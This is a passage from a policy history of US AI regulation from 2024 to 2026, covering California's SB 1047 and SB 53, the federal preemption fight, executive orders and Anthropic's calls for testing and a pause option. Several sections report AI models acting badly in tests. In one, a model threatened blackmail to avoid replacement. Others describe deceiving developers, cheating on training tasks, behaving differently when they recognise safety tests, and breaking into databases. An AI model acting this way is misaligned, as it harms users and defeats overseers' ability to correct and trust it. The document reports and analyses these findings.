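Newsom received the bill after the Assembly approved it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. He gave three reasons for rejecting it in his message to the state Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). First, the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous. Second, it ignored how people used a model, so even a basic function would face strict standards if a large system performed it. Third,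 he wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the $100 million training-cost requirement. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with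 a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional |
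| Ability to shut a model down | Compulsory | Optional |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for and mitigates catastrophic risks, how it protects its models from theft and whether it uses outside assessors. The company chooses its own standards, but the state can fine it for breaking them. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. This requirement covers unreleased models that a company might use for recursive self-improvement.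 Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

The law forbids companies to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. This new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to discover a danger, must rely on older, narrower law. The new protection also excludes contractors, including outside testers. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel.

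SB 53 follows Anthropic's July 2024 proposal in many respects. Both require companies to design their own safety protocols, penalize dishonesty about those protocols, allow 15 days to report incidents, and exclude contractors from whistleblower rules. But SB 53 omits shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom in August 2024 that, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety practices and risk little more than public disapproval.

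The fines do little to fix this. Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, and being first to market with a frontier model is worth far more than $1 million.

### Who supported SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the hedging of the previous year. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. It also warned that without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, so it had to change little at the time, but the law makes it harder for the company to abandon those practices later.

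The committee listed OpenAI, Google and Meta as neither supporters nor opponents. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025, asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European safety rules. SB 53 grants a small part of this request by letting the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group to which Google and Meta belong, took an "oppose unless amended" position together with the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step.

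The three groups wanted the law to cover risky models regardless of who made them. They argued that a small company could build a dangerous model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright, but some of its objections were out of date. In the letter reproduced by the Senate Rules Committee (2025), it criticized a $100 million threshold that was not in the final bill.

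Amodei has defended the revenue threshold as a way to spare small companies that are unlikely to build frontier models. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from extra compliance work. SB 53's exemption does appear to do so, because the law imposes no duties on startups below the computing threshold.

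### Why the second bill became law

The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, about the same margin as for SB 1047, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Part of the reason came from his group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Li had called Wiener's first bill "troubling", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, so it was hard to dismiss the group as supporters of that bill. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would disclose how they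 manage risk and governments would gain ways to check the disclosures. Wiener added disclosure rules to SB 53 the following month. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the experts may have given him the go-ahead.

Safety groups supported both bills and business groups resisted both, though in 2025 several business groups asked for amendments instead of simply opposing the bill. The main change among the developers was that Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the 2024 bill, fully supported the 2025 one, while OpenAI and Meta stopped short of the outright opposition they had expressed in 2024.

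Newsom probably signed SB 53 mainly because it demanded less of the industry than SB 1047, although his experts' report also made a disclosure law respectable. Two of his three objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, regardless of how people use them. The revenue threshold moved the law even further from what he said he wanted, and his experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. After the experts reported, legislators tried to satisfy opponents by removing compulsory audits, cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Dropping the audits went against the experts' emphasis on independent checks. If the report had been enough to win Newsom's signature, Wiener would have had little reason to accept these changes.

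### The first year of the law

Scott Singer and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026) is the most thorough study of how California is carrying out SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also reports that some dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, such as models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases.

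Singer and colleagues list basic choices that California still has to make as it puts the law into practice, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want more capacity for independent evaluation, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a plan for recursive self-improvement.

Their concern about incident reports points to a gap in the law's definitions. A developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and must report a model that deceives its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a database without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, the company would probably not have to tell the state. Yet officials would most want to study near misses of this kind before something worse happened.

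Enforcement will be small. The state's Department of Justice, which would bring any case, estimated that it needed eight staff and about $2 million a year. People who worked on the study also have ties to the organizations it discusses. Cuéllar, who helped lead the original expert group and then worked on the study, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI. Such moves are common in a field with few specialists, but they mean the study is not a fully independent audit of the law.

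The public has little official evidence so far. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and the summary will not name the companies involved.

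## 2025: the dispute over blocking state AI laws

While California's legislators were still amending SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from enforcing laws like it. In May 2025 they added a ten-year ban to President Trump's main tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the ban would have stopped states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

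The ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. When Congress preempts state laws, it normally sets a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990. This time it offered none, which it had almost never done before, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

In the Senate, Republicans were using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, but only if each provision affects the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband grants. Under the late June version, a state that took any of the new money and kept enforcing its AI laws also risked losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. According to Obsolete, Montana's share of that programme equalled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equalled 0.3%. New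 York, whose legislature had just passed a safety bill for frontier models, could have refused the money at little cost. The ban would have put the most pressure on poor rural states, few of which were trying to regulate frontier AI companies.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei argued against the ten-year ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June. He agreed that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and could weaken America against China, but said ten years was far too long because he thought AI might change the world within two. Without a federal plan, he said, the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

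Amodei's example of the danger came from Anthropic's own testing. The company had given a model access to a user's emails and let it learn that the user planned to replace it. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair unless he dropped the plan. Anthropic had contrived the situation, so the test showed what the model could do, but not how often it would do it. The example still suited Amodei's argument, since the public knew about the result only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it.

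He wanted Congress to require that kind of disclosure. His proposed federal transparency standard would make developers adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce the risks they found, and say what they had done to make a model safe before release. States could pass similar laws in the meantime, and the federal standard would later replace them.

So Amodei also favoured preemption, provided Congress wrote a national rule first. Jay Obernolte, the ban's main supporter in the House, had said much the same in February: "We can't preempt something with nothing." He then backed a bill that would block state laws without setting a national rule.

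*This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked Amodei's motives. It argued that readers should be sceptical whenever the head of an established firm asks for regulation, and that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way. The general warning is sensible, but the headline doesn't fit the proposal in the article, because a disclosure rule adds some cost for a competitor without keeping it off the market.

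### What the other companies wanted

OpenAI had asked for preemption months before the ban appeared. In a March submission to the White House, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would share information about risks and get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. The partnership would have imposed no binding duties in their place.

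The other companies' submissions varied, but by June most of the companies supported the ban. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* cites a Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it.

| Company | Request to the White House, early 2025 | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption with a voluntary federal framework | Lehane backed preemption; Altman warned against a patchwork |
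| Google | Preemption with a national framework for frontier models | Lobbied for the ban |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflicted with Trump's agenda | Lobbied for the ban |
| Andreessen Horowitz | A federal law overriding state limits on model development | Andreessen promoted the ban |
| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork, no explicit request | Lobbied for the ban |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption | Lobbied for the ban |
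| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption | Amodei opposed the ban |

Anthropic's membership in TechNet complicates its record. The trade group had suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. This proposal was closer to Amodei's position than to the ban, but it would have blocked SB 53 until Congress acted.

An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban came from Andreessen Horowitz and that the largest companies wanted it but feared looking greedy. By late June, executives were speaking more openly. Bloomberg's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reports that Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, called the ban "absolutely critical" to America's future, and that Fred Humphries of Microsoft warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security".

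Altman had made the same complaint to the Senate in May. PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* reported that he said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules and asked for one "light touch" federal framework. This was the best argument for preemption, although supporters of preemption exaggerated it. When Obsolete asked them for two state AI laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that backed the ban, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation but did not name two conflicting laws. A large company can usually follow the strictest version everywhere, but a small one still has to pay a lawyer to read all 57. That cost is a reason for a single national rule, which the ban did not contain.

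Altman and Amodei both argued from the speed of AI progress but reached different conclusions. Altman feared that a detailed rule that took years to write would be out of date by the time it took effect, and wanted an adaptable approach aimed at risky capabilities. Amodei feared that dangers would arise while states were forbidden to act. Both fears are reasonable, and together they favour simple rules that legislators can revise quickly. Either one makes a fixed ten-year ban on state AI laws hard to defend.

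### The Senate vote

The ban failed mainly because Republicans disagreed about it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, and rules on children's safety. She and Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the all-night voting, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

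Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for the Silicon Valley leaders and White House officials who had pushed the measure. But opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he could no longer save it, and several senators had objected to its length or wording more than to preemption itself.

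Amodei's article probably made little difference. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quoted it alongside statements from the Teamsters union and the Institute for Family Studies, so the ban's opponents found it useful. But 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. The Republicans who decided the outcome talked mostly about children, musicians and states' rights, and few mentioned dangerous frontier models.

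### Huang's reply to Amodei

Jensen Huang criticised Amodei in Paris on 11 June, six days after the article appeared. A reporter asked him about Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says, according to Fortune (2025).

Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should. He offered no quotation to support this claim about Amodei's motives. Anthropic responded that Huang was putting words in Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*. In a podcast interview in late July, Amodei called the claim an "outrageous lie". He said he had never argued for anything like a monopoly and wanted a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices.

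Amodei was right about the record. Days before Huang spoke, Amodei had asked for a rule that any developer could satisfy and that would also bind Anthropic. Huang may have been inferring his claim from Anthropic's existence, since a company that builds something it calls dangerous must think its own involvement makes things safer. That is a fair description of Anthropic's founding argument, and critics can reasonably find it self-flattering, but it is far from wanting everyone else to stop.

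His second complaint was about secrecy. Huang said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO slams Anthropic's chief over his claims* quoted him in its headline as saying, "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." This was his best point, and it supports Amodei's proposal. Outsiders can learn a lot by experimenting on an open-weight model, but not what tests the developer ran or which warnings it ignored, which a transparency standard would make public.

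Amodei had said that unemployment could reach 20%. Huang agreed that AI would change everyone's work and eliminate some jobs, but he expected more productive companies to hire more people. Growing companies often do, but total employment may not rise, because they may be taking business from competitors that shrink. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to say who was right. Whether AI developers should disclose their safety tests is a separate question.

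### Clark's speech and Sacks's accusation

In October the argument about motives reached the White House, after a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was then its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds they are clothes on a chair. But when people look closely at AI, Clark said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

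He meant that developers can neither fully explain nor predict what their systems do. He said that his argument did not depend on AI being conscious. His evidence included a boat-racing game from 2016, in which an AI that OpenAI had trained to score points drove in circles and set itself on fire instead of finishing the race. He also observed that AI was already writing parts of the software for its successors. He speculated that a future system might want to influence its successor's design, but said only that he could not rule this out.

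Clark's policy proposals were much milder than his imagery. He urged the public to force AI companies to release data on jobs, users' mental health and misbehaving models, but he did not ask for licences or a pause. He also said that a crisis was sure to come, and that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit fear, but it could equally be ordinary preparation for an emergency.

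On 14 October, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He added that the company was chiefly to blame for a state "regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

The factual claim in the second sentence is wrong. Lehane had counted 781 AI bills in the states by March, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. State laws already covered deepfakes, hiring, discrimination and artists' rights, subjects on which Anthropic had led no campaign. Sacks had a better case about frontier safety laws, which Anthropic supported more than any other large developer did. His only evidence about its motive was that it warned of danger and wanted rules, which a sincere company would also do.

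Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

### Amodei's answer and Hoffman's defence

Amodei published a longer reply on 21 October, much of it about Anthropic's loyalty. He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI plan, and cited studies to show that Claude was not unusually politically biased. None of this bears on regulatory capture, since a company can support a president and still want rules that hurt its rivals.

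He repeated that he preferred a federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He answered the charge about startups by pointing to SB 53's revenue exemption, an early version of which Anthropic had proposed. But he overstated the exemption when he said that the law applied only to the very largest companies.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers. That is true of startups that build products on Claude, but Anthropic could gain from the failure of a startup that trains its own model to compete with Claude. The revenue exemption is therefore a stronger defence than the argument about customers. Amodei's other evidence of good faith was that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The sacrifice may well have been sincere, but it concerned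 China and required no concession from him on domestic rules.

Reid Hoffman, the investor who had been suspicious of Musk's signature in 2023, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Fortune, 2025). He also praised the approach of Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticised unnamed labs that ignored safety. He said little about whether state laws were wise. Sacks dismissed the endorsement because Hoffman had funded Trump's opponents, and by this stage neither man was discussing what a law should require.

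### LeCun and the hacking report

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's habit of publicising its own lapses has drawn criticism. The sharpest criticism came in November, when Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Senator Chris Murphy responded that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once.

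Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He said they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

The first is that the evidence was weak. Other security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too few technical details for them to check its account, and Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes invented results during the attacks. LeCun did not say which part of the account he thought was false. By late 2026 AI models had broken into outside databases on their own, so Anthropic's account is no longer the only evidence of the general danger.

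The second claim, that regulation would eliminate open models, was a prediction about laws nobody had proposed in response to the report. The hackers had used a closed model, so the incident would be an odd choice for a campaign against open ones. A subtler version of LeCun's worry is that readers might conclude that open release is too dangerous, whatever Anthropic intended, because Anthropic could close the hackers' accounts but nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model.

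In Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei denied that he had ever sought a ban on open-weight AI. Nothing he proposed in 2025 contradicts this, but compulsory testing could make some open releases impractical.

### The December executive order

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to pass preemption, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then acted alone. On 11 December he signed the order that became the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and threatens states that stand in its way:

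- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of the broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states that refused to suspend their AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
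- Sacks and the president's science adviser would draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI.

The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that without authority from Congress or a court. OpenAI's Lehane had already written in a footnote to his March proposal that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The National Law Review identified that line as a possible problem for the order's defenders. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, also expected legal obstacles and thought the order's full effect was uncertain.

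In the order, Trump criticised only one law by name, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But he also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and a lawyer could try that argument against SB 53. The planned federal disclosure standard resembled Amodei's proposal, but Amodei wanted state laws to stand until a federal one replaced them, while Trump set out to challenge the state laws first. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after Trump signed the order.

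## January to July 2026: from disclosure rules to mandatory testing

When California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Amodei still thought disclosure laws were the right place to start. By June he wanted the federal government to be able to block or withdraw a dangerous model. In July he joined more than a thousand employees of AI companies in asking for tools to slow the whole field down. He said the main reason for the change was a model Anthropic had built in the meantime.

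### The January essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. This "country of geniuses" stood for the AI he expected within a few years, possibly one or two. He then listed what a national security adviser ought to worry about. The country might have hostile aims of its own. If it instead followed orders, terrorists could use it to kill on a large scale, or a dictator or a company could use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work, and its inventions might upset societies in unforeseen ways.

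Amodei's most concrete argument is about terrorism. The few people able to make and release a plague are highly trained, usually have careers to lose and rarely want to kill strangers, while most people who do want to kill strangers lack the skill. An AI that could guide anyone through the work would give them that skill, and he expected one of them to use it sooner or later.

Amodei used laboratory results as evidence for the danger of hostile AI. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and the model then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions. In another, Claude cheated on its training tasks after researchers told it not to, and its behaviour then got worse in unrelated ways. Critics call such experiments artificial. Amodei answered that ordinary training might contain similar traps that nobody had noticed, and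 that the cheating had occurred in real training environments.

Even so, he wanted government action to be "surgical", meaning as simple as possible and no more burdensome than necessary. He wanted this in part because he thought regulations often backfire and bind people who doubt the danger and might be right. He wanted transparency laws to come first. If the disclosures revealed a specific danger, legislators could then write a stronger law aimed at it.

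That plan fits badly with Amodei's own forecast that AI might be able to build its own successors within one or two years, because the plan needs two rounds of legislation with time between them to collect evidence.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with the essay's main message but objected to its treatment of people who are more worried than Amodei. Amodei had warned against "doomerism", by which he meant believing that doom is inevitable or thinking about AI in a "quasi-religious" way. Greenblatt thought this label dismissed people who had reasoned their way to a high estimate of the risk. He estimated about a 40% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would take over. He argued that once AI automated AI research, systems might quickly become vastly more capable than people, and he did not expect current methods to control them. He complained that Amodei had not engaged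 with that possibility.

Greenblatt was mostly right. Amodei did give reasons to doubt that takeover is inevitable, writing that simple theories about how AI will behave often turn out wrong and that real models have a jumble of humanlike traits instead of one fixed goal. But a person who puts the chance at 40% already accepts that takeover isn't inevitable. The size of the estimate matters for policy because a disclosure law is a feeble response to a 40% chance of losing control. Greenblatt also wanted Amodei to separate what a sensible government should do from what was politically possible at the time. Amodei had blurred the two by citing the risk of a backlash as a reason for moderation.

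### Davos and New Delhi

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Huang said there that AI still needed trillions of dollars of infrastructure. In a podcast interview the same month, he complained that respected people had done damage with stories about the end of the world, and questioned the motives of executives who ask governments for regulation.

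At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February, Altman said that the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI's Altman* (2026). In the fuller quotation in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), he wanted such a body mainly for international coordination and quick responses to changing circumstances.

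Nine months earlier, Altman had told the Senate that requiring government approval for AI would be "disastrous". The two statements don't strictly conflict, since a coordinating body doesn't have to approve anything, but his tone had changed a lot. He gave powerful open-source biology models, which OpenAI's competitors might release, as an example of a danger. He proposed no duty that would have applied to OpenAI immediately.

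### Claude Mythos Preview and the executive order

In April Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, saying it was too good at finding flaws in software. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that some researchers were wary, because calling a product too dangerous to sell can also be a way to advertise it. But Anthropic reported that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The model found them faster than engineers could repair them.

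After spending 2025 trying to prevent AI rules, the Trump administration drafted an order on AI and cyberattacks. Trump was due to sign a broad version on 21 May but called off the event, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to PBS, Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PBS also reported that the review period in the final order was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

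He signed the narrower version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The order also created a Treasury-led clearing house to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

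The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or approval. It also covered only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not have qualified for review. The voluntary testing was only partly new. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department. The order mainly added the intelligence agencies' involvement and an agreed period of early access.

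### Anthropic asks for an option to pause

Two days later Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which presented internal evidence that AI was speeding up the company's research. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. Code per engineer had risen eightfold, but Favaro and Clark warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity because it measured quantity, not quality. Three experiments are more informative than these figures.

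In the first, researchers asked each new Claude model to speed up code that trained a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needed four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, but each model had the same task, so the improvement between models is real.

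In the second experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on the unsolved safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's score and the score the strong model gets after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a score of 70 would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

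The third was about judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. This test favours the AI because the researcher had chosen badly in every case. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time.

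These results are good evidence that AI could carry out research very quickly once somebody had chosen the question, but much weaker evidence that it could choose the question itself. Favaro and Clark accepted that this gap remained. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that AI-written code showed the technology was helpful but was not "a great leap". That is reasonable for the code figures alone, but it doesn't account for the first two experiments.

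Anthropic said in the post that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", and promised research on how to create that option. It expected to slow down itself if the other leading developers did so in a way that everyone could verify. News reports overstated this by describing the post as a call to slow down. Semafor, for example, wrote that Anthropic had "called for a slowdown in global AI development".

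Favaro and Clark explained why an agreement to pause would be difficult. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips involved have many other uses. A company that kept going in secret could take the lead, so each would have a strong motive to cheat. Any agreement would also have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Countries took decades to build inspection systems for nuclear missiles. Favaro and Clark also argued that if one lab stopped alone, it would mostly change which company was in front.

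In January, Amodei wrote that he could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop building AI. By June, Anthropic was proposing to study the checks that would make an agreement to stop credible.

Giansiracusa said of the request, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," and added that Amodei seemed to want to "keep going full speed ahead". He also saw no chance of a slowdown, because he thought Musk would never agree to one. Outlook Business quoted Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and frequent critic of the AI companies, as saying that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". He linked this to Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

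The timing supports their suspicion. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share sale the week before, after investors valued it at $965 billion. In February it had abandoned a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

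Kaplan's reason is consistent with the June post and is what one would expect from a company in a race it can't end alone. But Anthropic had replaced a promise that could have constrained it with one that currently didn't, since it promised to stop if its rivals verifiably stopped, and nobody could verify that. The June promise is therefore poor evidence of sincerity. Paying for research on verification would be better evidence, because success would make the promise harder to escape. Giansiracusa's point about Musk concerns whether a slowdown could happen, not whether Anthropic wanted one. Musk did endorse Amodei's call to slow down in September, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

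Sacks replied that Anthropic had warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote. This description is fair, but it is an objection only if Anthropic could make the world safer by stopping on its own, which Sacks did not argue.

### "Policy on the AI Exponential"

About a week after the post on self-improving AI, Amodei published the essay in which he said transparency was no longer enough. He drew on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy to explain why he had previously put disclosure first. When the company set requirements for future models in advance, he wrote, unimportant ones could take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a law is much harder to change.

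He now thought the dangers were specific enough. He said Mythos Preview had shown "beyond doubt" that AI models were tools of national strategic importance that could disrupt banks, infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own not long after.

Mythos Preview is strong evidence about cyberattacks, but Amodei also wanted compulsory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He was still relying mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments for those three, as he had in January. The better argument for including them is that AI models' hacking ability had gone from modest to alarming very quickly, and the same could happen in biology. Regular tests are the easiest way to notice if it does. Tests also burden developers much less than a ban does, so they need less evidence to justify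 them.

Amodei's model for the new system was the regulation of aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. The comparison with aircraft works well in that the public does not rely on a manufacturer's word that its plane is safe. It works less well for loss of control, because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, may behave differently when it recognises a test. In January Amodei had reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some safety tests as tests, and that another model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings so that it treated a test as real. Passing a test for loss of control is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an aircraft's certificate. Amodei did not address this problem in the June essay.

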